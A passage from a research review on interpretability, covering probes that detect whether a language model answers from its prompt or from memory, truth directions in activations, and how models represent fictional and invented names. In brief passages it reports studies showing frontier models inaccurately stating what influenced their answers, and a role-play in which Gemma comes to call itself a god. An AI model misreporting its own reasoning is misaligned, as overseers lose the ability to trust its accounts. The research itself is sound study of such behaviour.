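In the decoy control, which tested for copying, Brink and colleagues used passages that contained the right answer word for word but in an unrelated context. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%. A more complex probe, a small neural network that had done slightly better on AttriWiki, fell to 54.1%, close to chance, and had apparently learned to detect repeated names. The linear probe relies on more than repetition, but a matching name in the passage still often leads to apparent errors. Some of these may be correct classifications, because the name's presence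 in the passage could have helped the model produce it. Brink and colleagues did not verify that the passages were irrelevant.

None of the controls accounts for confidence. A model may be more certain of a name it can copy than of one it has to recall, and nobody matched the two groups for the probability the model gave its answer. The 87.1% result doesn't settle this, since the model is probably very sure of an answer available from both sources.

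A probe could also be detecting confidence, instead of the answer's source, on conflict prompts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when memory and context openly conflict, each unit of log-popularity lowers the odds of following the context by 31–40%. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models, though not the largest, Qwen3-32B, answered from memory more often for frequently mentioned countries. In many models, a probe that detected only how well the model knows a subject would therefore predict fairly often whether the answer came from the prompt or from memory. Tighidet and colleagues found that a probe on the first token of the prompt performed at chance, but that token is often just "The" or a fragment of a name, so it carries little information about how familiar the subject is.

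The same doubt applies to the link between an answer's source and whether it is wrong. Brink and colleagues compared answers where the probe's reading matched the source the model needed with answers where it didn't. When only memory could supply the answer, answers that the probe classified as coming from the irrelevant passage were wrong up to about 70% more often. When only the passage could supply it, answers classified as coming from memory were wrong about 30% more often. Relying on the wrong source is a plausible cause, but a model would also make more errors when uncertain, and a probe sensitive to uncertainty would produce the same pattern. Many answers were also wrong when the probe's reading matched the source the model needed.

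The second case also shows that the label "memory" is imprecise. The model had already failed to answer these questions without the passage, so the answers the probe attributed to memory were usually guesses. The probe may be separating copied answers from all others, whether the model recalled, inferred or invented them.

### Switching the channel

Changing a model's activations can change whether it answers from the prompt or from memory, so the activations do more than reflect that choice. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions to ignore the context or to use only the context. They then searched for a single direction at layer 16 that carried the instruction. When they deleted the instruction and set the activation's component along that direction to −6 for memory or +6 for context, the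 model gave both the memory answer and the context answer correctly for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version of the model, which had not had this training.

This direction controls which source the model will use for its answer. The model settled on a source by about layer 16, but the answer from the context became readable only around layer 24. A model could have such a switch without keeping any record of which source it used.

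Copying from the prompt is also easier to induce than recall from memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters using the difference in activations between passages that stated a false answer to the question and passages that mentioned it in an irrelevant context. Making a model copy took a tenth of the steering strength needed to make it recall. Steering toward copying worked at several places in the prompt, while steering toward recall worked only at the false answer itself and made the output less fluent. This fits the idea that the activations mainly mark copying, and that models recall when copying is suppressed.

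Part of that suppression may happen in the last layer. In *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025), switching off 12 neurons in that layer made Phi-1.5 copy from the prompt more often. However, only 0.4% of its answers from memory changed to answers from the prompt, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were switched off.

### Reporting the channel

A lasting record of an answer's source would still be available after the answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Context or Knowledge* by asking four OLMo and Qwen models where an answer had come from. When the document in the prompt contained "The capital of France is Paris", a model attributed its answer "Paris" to the document. When the document was about the capital of Canada instead, the model gave the same answer but attributed it to its own knowledge.

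The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report. After the model had answered, but before asking it about the source, they changed the computations it had stored for earlier tokens. Removing or replacing the document never changed the report, even though the models could quote the replacement. When the researchers replaced the stored computations for the question and answer with those from a run with a different document, every report changed to match that run, although the wording was identical. The reports therefore depended on something the models computed while answering, rather than on rereading the document or judging the answer by its wording. Llama's verdict on prefilled answers similarly depended on its stored computations for the question.

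In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues found directions in these stored computations that reversed nearly all the reports. The same directions, applied while the model was still answering, also switched the source of the answer in 51–85% of cases, even against the instructions. Random directions did so in at most 4.1% of cases, except in one condition, where they reached 24%. This is the best evidence here that the choice between prompt and memory leaves a trace that a model can report. But the trace may mark that a document supports the answer rather than that the model used it, a possibility Afendulev and colleagues leave open. A model that reads that Paris is the capital of France, for example, would have said "Paris" anyway.

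Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, applied a stricter test, which counts information as influencing an answer only if the model rarely gives that answer without it. They asked models questions together with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model adopted the suggested answer, the suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer at most once in the four repeats, and as not influential if the model gave it at least three times.

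Eleven frontier models had to state what they had relied on. Their balanced accuracy was only 0.50–0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Nine of them each acknowledged 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also said it had been influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the models' own answers, correcting only the final line about what the answer relied on. The accuracy of that line rose to 0.85–0.90. However, a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score 0.76–0.89, because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves. Answers that match the suggestion are a fairer test, since the rule does no better than guessing on them. On these answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77. The skill was partly tied to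 the kind of source. Training only on users' suggestions lowered the same model's accuracy about tool output from 0.72 to 0.53.

By this stricter standard, most passages had no influence in Brink and colleagues' test where the prompt and the model's memory were each sufficient, because the model could answer without the passage. Yet the probe attributed 87.1% of those answers to the prompt. Both results can be right, since a model can copy an answer that it could also have recalled. An answer's source can mean the process that produced it or what it depended on, and a probe trained to identify one may be wrong about the other.

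### Everything in the weights counts as one source

Even a perfect probe for the channel would show only whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, which is the coarsest kind of provenance. If a model had learned in training that the lighthouse at Tarrow Head went dark in 1907, the probe would read "memory" whether the date came from the novel, the forum post or the encyclopedia, because the probe's training labels didn't distinguish these sources. A model that correctly reports "my own knowledge" is like a person who knows they didn't read something just now but can't say whether they learned it from a newspaper or a film.

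The trace that Afendulev and colleagues found has the same limit. It forms while the model answers, so it can show that the answer did not come from the document in the prompt, but not which training text the model learned the fact from. Finding that out requires comparing facts that are all stored in the weights but were learned from different kinds of text.

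## Truth directions and the reliability of surrounding text

A model that keeps no record of which text taught it a fact might still register something coarser, such as whether a statement agrees with most of what it has learned. Researchers have found "truth directions" in activation space, along which true and false statements separate. "Paris is in France" falls towards one end and "Paris is in Canada" towards the other. Such a direction may simply mark what is true about the world, or it may have begun in training as an estimate of how reliable the current text is, which would make it a rough form of provenance.

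### How researchers found truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for such a direction without labelling any statement as true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. If a probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the method looks for the direction that minimises

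L = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rules out the useless solution of 0.5 for both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe beat the models' own answers by 4% on average. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the models to answer wrongly. However, a probe that tracked what most people believe, or what a character in the text believes, would satisfy the formula equally well, because those properties also take opposite values for a statement and its negation.

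In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations from simple sentences about cities, animals and other topics, each labelled true or false. The network separated the true sentences from the false ones, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that it failed on sentences containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a simpler probe. It takes the average activation for true statements, μ⁺, and for false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference as the direction:

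θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  p(true) = σ(θ · (h − μ)),

with σ as before and μ the average of all the activations. Suppose activations had only two numbers, two true statements had (4, 1) and (2, 1), and two false ones had (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so θ is (2, −1), and the overall average is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (2.5, 1) lies (0.5, −0.5) from that average. Its score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82% that it is true.

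Marks and Tegmark distinguished a statement's truth from its probability as text. When LLaMA-2-70B completes "The city of Paris is not in" with a country, the most probable choice is "France", which makes the sentence false. True negated sentences about cities therefore tended to be less probable than false ones (r = −0.63). Probes trained on one set of statements often worked on others with a different topic or structure, particularly in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds shared a direction.

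The activations also affected the models' verdicts. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Copying only the activations at the end of the sentence moved the answer towards "TRUE". Changing activations along the difference-of-means direction influenced such verdicts more than changing them along directions from other kinds of probe.

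### Why marking truth lowers prediction error

Next-token training rewards a model only for predicting text, so sorting statements into true and false must help with prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it helps because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

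They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether events happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were marked certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is only loose support, because the labels reflect what the article reports. In "the minister did not resign", the resignation is labeled false even though the report may be accurate.

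The main evidence comes from an artificial dataset. Each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from all the attributes, as in "France, Tokyo, Churchill, Swedish". The true and false examples don't differ in style, so a model can't use style to identify the false ones.

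Consider a model that has memorised the facts and has read as far as "Churchill". If the text began "France, Paris", the model should be almost certain of "British". If it began "France, Tokyo", any attribute is equally likely. A model that ignores the first pair has to give "British" a probability of about ρ in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. When there are very many attributes, this costs on average

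H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction. The cost is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The reward for marking truth can therefore be small, though it never quite disappears while some examples are false.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a very small transformer computes the mark. It has one attention layer, which averages over the tokens read so far, followed by a normalisation step that rescales every activation to the same length. Training produces a matrix W that transforms subjects x and attributes y roughly as follows:

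W eₓ = −α₁ eₓ + β₁ u_g(x)
W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y.

Here e is the direction for a token that the model has read, and u is the direction for predicting it. g(x) is the correct attribute of x, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and all the coefficients are positive. "France" therefore adds u for "Paris" and subtracts e for "France", while "Paris" adds e for "France" and subtracts u for "Paris". These cancel when attention combines them. "France" and "Tokyo" do not cancel, because "Tokyo" adds e for "Japan" and subtracts u for "Tokyo". If every coefficient is 1, the sum is zero for the true pair and a vector of squared length 4 for the false pair.

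Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. After a true pair, the activation is shorter, so rescaling enlarges everything else in it, including the prediction that Churchill was British. After a false pair, the leftovers take up part of the fixed length, so the prediction is weaker. Rescaling also enlarges a component that is the same in every example, and a linear probe can use that component's size to detect whether the pair is true. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at the first attribute in this model.

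They then trained all the parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the examples true. In the first phase of learning, which took less than 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts. It then predicted the factually correct second attribute with near certainty, even in false examples, which usually had a different attribute there. The second phase came after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when a linear probe could first detect whether the first pair was true. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the memorised attribute in false examples. The second phase came later when false examples were rarer. It still occurred when they made up only 0.1% of the data, but not when there were none.

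A statement is "true" in this world if it pairs a subject with the attribute that usually appears with it in the training data. The model has no other access to truth, so if most of its training texts repeated an error, it would treat that error as true.

### From the toy model to real ones

The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences with matching truth values. Pretrained models are a harder test because nobody arranged their training data this way. The researchers had Llama-3-8B predict the last word of sentences about which language someone speaks. The probability of the correct word was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

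That drop could be imitation, since a model given two wrong answers may continue with a third without representing any of them as false. To test whether a truth direction was involved, the researchers added 3(μ⁺ − μ⁻) to the activations at layer 11. The probability of the correct word tended to rise, even after false sentences. They report no comparison with a random direction, so how much of the rise is specific to the truth direction is unclear.

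The researchers looked for the two phases in a real model, using copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. They gave each copy a factual statement to complete after text that was either entirely true or entirely false. They then used a probe to predict, from the activations on that final statement, whether the preceding text was true or false. The table gives the probe's score as AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks the two kinds in the wrong order.

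| Training step | Correct word ranked first | AUC for the truth of the preceding text | Extra entropy after false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorisation rose quickly at first and then more slowly, while the effect of false text kept growing. The phases overlapped much more than in the toy model, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalisation creates the mark for truth in Pythia, where the mark builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore explains why such a mark would be useful, but probably not how large models compute it.

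The Pythia probe reads a property of the surrounding text. In each artificial example, both attributes were always right or wrong together, so the examples could not separate "this statement is false" from "this text is unreliable". But only the text's unreliability helps to predict what comes next. On this account, each statement that the model can check against its memory is evidence about how reliable the text is, and that evidence determines how much weight the model gives its memorised answer when it predicts the next statement. The formula for ideal prediction requires this kind of inference, with "reliable" and "unreliable" as the kinds of text.

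Such an estimate would be about the text in the model's context, not about where its stored knowledge came from. A prompt that agreed with the model's memory would look reliable no matter what kind of document the memory came from.

### How context moves a statement

If the direction partly reflects the surrounding text, changing that text should change a statement's position along the direction. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Some items paired a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest days, with premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere". Others paired a description of a picture the models never saw, such as "Four children are playing in some water", with a conclusion, such as "The children are wet".

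Relevant premises moved the conclusions the right way, even for probes trained on statements without premises. To find out whether irrelevant text moved them too, the researchers replaced the premise with one that had no bearing on the conclusion, or with random characters. They calculated the error as

E = |p(H after irrelevant text) − p(H alone)| / |p(H after premise) − p(H alone)|,

where H is the conclusion. E is zero if irrelevant text has no effect, and 1 if it has as much effect as a relevant premise. For difference-of-means probes on Llama2-7b, trained without premises, random characters scored 0.68 on the science questions and 0.99 on the pictures. Irrelevant premises scored 0.79 and 1.10. Training the probes on examples with premises lowered the scores to between 0.51 and 0.73, so irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text. The 13-billion-parameter version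 of the model was not consistently better.

Schouten and colleagues also labelled the same premises "incorrect", which helps distinguish between the two readings of a truth direction. The science premises are true, so the label should make no difference if the probe reflects the model's own knowledge. If the probe reflects the text, a premise labelled incorrect should give the answer no support. The average probability of a supported answer was 0.71 after a premise labelled correct, 0.54 after one labelled incorrect and 0.49 with no premise, so the probe mostly reflected the text.

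The picture descriptions gave a different result. The model could learn what the picture showed only from the text, yet the probabilities were 0.60 after a description labelled correct and 0.61 after one labelled incorrect. Apparently, mentioning children in water was enough to raise the probability for "the children are wet", even when the description was labelled incorrect. This fits neither reading and suggests that the probe was partly detecting which ideas go together.

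Another experiment changed Llama2-13b's activations instead of the text. Shifting the premises towards "false" lowered the probability of conclusions that followed from them by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of conclusions that contradicted them. The position of one statement along the truth direction therefore influences the position of the next. Since these statements were logically connected, the effect may have come from logical inference rather than an assessment of the text's reliability.

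The direction itself also changes with context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters support or reject statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement they subtracted the activations behind the false response from those behind the true one, and measured the angle between the resulting vectors with context (v_c) and without it (v_n):

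cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| |v_n|).

The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers. They came closer together in the middle layers but never fully aligned, and in later layers the angle between them either stayed the same or grew again. The angle was larger for passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge than for passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than several kinds of random text did.

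Relevance did not always have this effect. In Qwen3-4B, a relevant film synopsis turned the vector 12 degrees less than random paragraphs from Wikipedia did. In the two smaller models, a relevant passage instead tended to lengthen the vector, which separates true from false more widely. These vectors should be interpreted cautiously because the prompts told the model which response to give, so each vector includes the difference between those instructions. Larger changes in angle also did not consistently accompany larger changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False".

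### Statements that look unlike training text

The wording of the statement matters too. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and made them look less like ordinary text, while keeping their meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value. To measure how unusual a statement was, they used perplexity,

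PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where u₁ to u_N are the statement's tokens. Perplexity is high when the model finds the tokens surprising. In OLMo, whose training data are public, high-perplexity statements did contain rarer sequences of words.

Unlike most earlier studies, Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements. A probe trained on normal sentences might fail on misspelled ones only because the direction has moved, but if a new probe also does badly, true and false statements have become harder to separate.

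On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B began with AUCs of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. On a standardised scale where zero means no decline, the slope was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a small neural network. It was steeper, at −0.64, when the researchers asked the model directly and used the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Across ten models, slopes for the neural network ranged from −0.07 in Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 in Llama-3.1-70B, so greater size did not prevent the decline. The decline also appeared on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, where the slope (−0.67) was no flatter than for the full set of questions (−0.53).

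Unusual wording only partly explains why the separation between true and false statements weakens. Translation barely raised perplexity but reduced the separation more than most other changes did. Negation affected neither, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes rather than the models' activations. Separation was not consistently more robust for familiar subjects either. It held up well for statements about sociology and marketing but often not for statements about history, even though the history questions were well represented, as measured by perplexity.

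The decline is better explained by the model failing to retrieve the stored fact than by typos making the text seem unreliable. Careless spelling is a sign of a careless source, but if that were the only effect, typos would shift true and false statements by the same amount, and a new probe could still separate them. In the toy model, "France" and "Paris" cancel only because the model recognises both. If it doesn't recognise "Frnace", nothing cancels and a true statement looks like a false one. The result is therefore good evidence that truth directions depend on successful recall, but it doesn't help to decide between the two readings.

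### Truth about the world or truth according to the text

Some of the apparent instability of truth directions comes from where and how researchers probe the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true sentences of that kind from false ones almost perfectly, but they labeled almost all true sentences containing "not" as false and almost all false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences worked on both kinds. A study that probed only an early layer might wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of truth, because that representation forms in later layers.

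The prompt also changed the direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. The added question also made truth seem more uniform across subjects, since probes trained on one-step or two-step arithmetic then worked almost perfectly on facts about cities. Counting remained difficult, though. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82.

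*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for a stable direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, everyday facts, logic and truth within fiction, worked well on the other four. The probes failed when the prompt began "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", which makes a false statement the expected one. A probe trained under that prompt scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false ones above true ones, apparently because it had learned which statements the prompt called for.

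But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the dishonest speaker's statements. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them. The two readings could then both be right, about different directions in the same model. When the researchers intervened on these directions, however, only the specialised ones made the model more confident of correct answers, and the general one made it slightly worse. By the standards used earlier, general truth is decodable, but there is little sign that the model uses it.

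The joint probe had also seen every type of prompt in training, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new one. Lampinen and colleagues ran into this problem. Besides using the role-play conversations already described, they told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly, which reversed the truth direction for ordinary science questions. They then trained the probe on normal and opposite-day examples together and found a direction that worked on both. That direction still reversed during role-play, on questions related to the role. When the script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings alternated as the speaker changed.

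These reversals are hard to explain as changes in the model's knowledge, which can't change with each turn of an argument. They don't fit a simple estimate of reliability either. If the model had marked the whole conversation as unreliable, the probe's readings for basic science should have moved too, but they hardly did. The model's answers followed the same pattern. After the conversation in which an AI comes to call itself a god, Gemma still answered 95% of the general factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on questions about the conversation's topic fell from 78% to zero. The probe seems to have tracked what would count as correct for the model's current role there.

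The evidence as a whole favours the view that the directions probes usually find track what is true according to the text, rather than what is true about the world. This view has to allow that the text can set a role or a task as well as a level of reliability. Both readings predict the same result for a statement on its own, because the model has little to go on besides its memory. When the context gives the model a reason to say something else, the usual directions tend to follow the context. Ravfogel and colleagues' account would predict this, since a mark that training shaped to predict text has to follow the text.

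No study has yet decisively tested the reliability account in a large model. Researchers could mix true and false statements within one text, so that each statement's truth varies independently of the reliability of the text around it, and check which of the two a probe tracks. They could also run a related test on existing fiction, where a sentence about Sherlock Holmes can be true in the stories but false about the real London.

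## Fictional, invented, true and false statements

Bikini Bottom is a fictional city in the Pacific Ocean, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Norminsk is a randomly generated name that doesn't refer to a city even in fiction. A language model's training data probably mentions Bikini Bottom many times and Norminsk never. If models track whether a city is fictional, their activations should distinguish Bikini Bottom from real cities, even equally famous ones. If they track only how familiar a name is, Bikini Bottom should resemble a real city of similar fame, and Norminsk should stand out.

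Language models are trained on enough fiction to learn how it differs from fact. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an analysis that found about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

### Moving a group of statements across the boundary

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared fictional and newly invented statements in 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements covered three subjects, and each type included both plain and negated sentences. These are shortened examples:

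| Type | Cities | Medicine | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India | Pentobarbital treats insomnia | A hoagy is an Italian sandwich |
| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | Vancomycin does not treat lower respiratory infections | A decalogue is an astronomer |
| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | The Trump Virus treats Xenovirus Takis-B | A snozzberry is a type of berry |
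| Invented, modelled on real names | Norminsk is in Jamoates | Alumil treats reticers | A dostab is a scencer |
| Invented, modelled on fictional names | Eustapor is in Oklanian | Clith Fire treats Lithimerol | A tsngawnol is a hapxay |

The fictional cities and drugs came from reference lists and a spoof medical guide. The fictional words came from Roald Dahl's books and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages made up for the screen. A program generated the invented names by stringing letters together based on which letters tend to follow others. One set imitated the real names and the other imitated the fictional names, so that the look of the names alone could not explain a difference between fictional and invented statements. The researchers then searched databases and the web and removed any invented name that already existed.

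They first trained a linear probe to accept true statements and reject everything else. Then they moved one group, such as the fictional statements, to the "true" side and trained the probe again. The new boundary has to take in that group. If the group's activations lie close to those of true statements, the boundary can stay roughly where it was. If they lie elsewhere, it may have to tilt so far that some true statements end up on the wrong side. The researchers measured stability by counting these losses among true statements that the probe had not seen in training:

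retraction rate = (true statements accepted before and rejected after) / (true statements accepted before).

If the first probe accepts 300 true statements and the second rejects 6 of them, the rate is 2%.

In a second version of the test, the researchers wrote a prompt with 100 statements from one group followed by a true statement, and asked the model whether the final statement was true, false or neither. A retraction here is a statement that the model called true without the 100 statements but false or neither with them. The table shows the median retraction rate across models for the two subjects with the largest differences.

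| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, modelled on real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, modelled on fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, only those true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Retraining the probe had much less effect. The median rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for word meanings. Relabelling invented statements often had at least as much effect as relabelling fictional ones, mainly in medicine and word meanings, but the order of the groups was less consistent than with prompts. Relabelling changes only the researchers' labels, not the model's activations, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can usually be moved to include another group with little change to how it classifies the rest. The low rates therefore show that true statements remain easy to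 separate from the others, but they are little evidence of whether fictional statements lie nearer to true ones than invented statements do.

Dies and colleagues attribute the larger effect of the invented statements to their unfamiliarity. As a check, they measured the probability that the models assigned to the key words at the end of each statement. On average, it was highest for true statements, followed by false and then fictional ones, and lowest for the two invented sets. In 15 of the 21 models, the true statements that the model retracted also tended to involve rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard".

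The fictional and invented statements differ in more than familiarity, though. Many fictional statements mention something real, such as the Pacific Ocean or berries, while the invented ones often contain no meaningful noun. A model can partly interpret "A snozzberry is a type of berry" even if the word "snozzberry" never appeared in its training data. Some of the fiction is also obscure, since few people write about Dothraki nouns or the diseases in a spoof guide.

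The prompt results could also have another explanation. A hundred lines of nonsense may indicate that the text is unreliable, or that "neither" is the expected answer. The model's answers would then depend on the text in the prompt, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, rather than on any mark on its knowledge of Surat.

This design also could not have revealed a separate mark for fiction, because the fictional statements were less familiar than both the true and the false ones. A probe that separates fictional from true statements could be using either fictionality or unfamiliarity. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully isolate familiarity from the properties that accompany it.

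### A stability score for each statement

A follow-up from September 2026, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, replaces the relabelling of whole groups with a score for each statement. The score is the share of other statements that leave the model's support for a given statement intact:

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

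P is a statement that a probe classifies as true for the model. The statements x are all the others that the probe does not classify as false, including invented ones on which the model should suspend judgement. The threshold t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements classified as true. A second probe estimates Pr(P | x) from sentences of the form "Given x, P". If P's estimated probability stays above t in 80 of 100 such sentences, P scores 0.8.

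Across 12 models, the typical average score was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicine. A statement's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its score. The researchers then paired statements with similar probabilities and had a simulated user challenge the model three times. The less stable statement of each pair moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11.

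The scores are hard to interpret because of how the researchers trained the second probe. When x was true or invented, they gave "Given x, P" the same label as P alone. A perfect probe would therefore give nearly every true statement a score close to 1, and a lower score partly reflects how much an extra clause changes the probe's output.

The follow-up also dropped the fictional statements, so it does not retest whether a model treats fictional places like Bikini Bottom differently from invented ones like Norminsk. It does measure more finely how firmly a model treats "Surat is in India" as true.

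### Names that the model does not recognise

Other experiments look at the names themselves, in models with no further training. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about nonexistent things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from the fifth layer on.

The same model also distinguished obscure real things from well-known ones. The output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. The signal therefore may not mark nonexistence specifically, since it varies with how well the model knows a name. Some of it is present before the model has computed anything, because the length of the name's input vector was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. Names like Norlandia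 look made up, and that alone may help a probe.

Despite this signal, the model invented answers for about 70% of the nonexistent things. When Galeone and colleagues added the difference between the average activations for nonexistent and real things to the model's activations, it refused less often. Adding a direction built from words that typically open a cautious answer cut invented answers to about 40%. The model's unfamiliarity with a name is therefore easy to decode, but the directions that best reveal it don't make the model decline to answer.

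*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) examines what Phi-2, a small model, retrieves when it answers confidently about something that doesn't exist. One prompt described Mount Cook as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps and ended with "rises to". The other was identical except that it named an invented mountain, Mount Silverhorn. Phi-2 gave a specific height for both, 3,724 metres for Mount Cook and about 2,800 for Silverhorn. Its uncertainty about the next token was also nearly the same, with an entropy of 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the invented one.

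To see what separated the two cases, Tuomi subtracted one activation from the other and converted the difference into scores for words:

Δ = (h_Cook − h_Silverhorn) · Wᵀ,

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into predictions. Subtracting removes whatever the prompts have in common. The words on Mount Cook's side included "volcano" and "climbers", while Silverhorn's side had only round numbers such as 1100, 1200 and 1300. The model had facts to draw on for one mountain and only a sense of how high mountains tend to be for the other. Nikola Tesla's name likewise brought up "alternating", as in alternating current, while an invented inventor, Ludvig von Vogelkirche, brought up only pieces of his own name. The contrast persisted when real and invented names had the same number of tokens.

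Tuomi found nothing in these readings that marked an answer as invented. This is weak evidence that no such marker exists, because the method detects only what lines up with the model's vocabulary, and the published cases are the clearest of several hundred. However, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on a small model's activations also contained no group of features for made-up answers, though it did contain one for polite refusals. The paper mentions an account that would explain this, in which a model declines to answer by default and features for recognised names switch the default off. Such a model would need to represent what it recognises, but would not need a separate signal for what is unreal.

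Tuomi calls Silverhorn "fictional", but nobody has written a story about it. Like Norminsk, it is an invented name, so it can only test how a model handles something unfamiliar. Mount Doom from *The Lord of the Rings* would be a better test of fiction, because a model can retrieve plenty of information about it.

### Famous fiction, when someone asks

Models recognise famous fiction when asked whether it is real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Some names were real, some came from well-known fiction and some, like tavoxidine, were made up for the test. Before any further training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* 3%.

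| Model | Real names minus famous fiction | Real names minus made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 points | 87.4 points |
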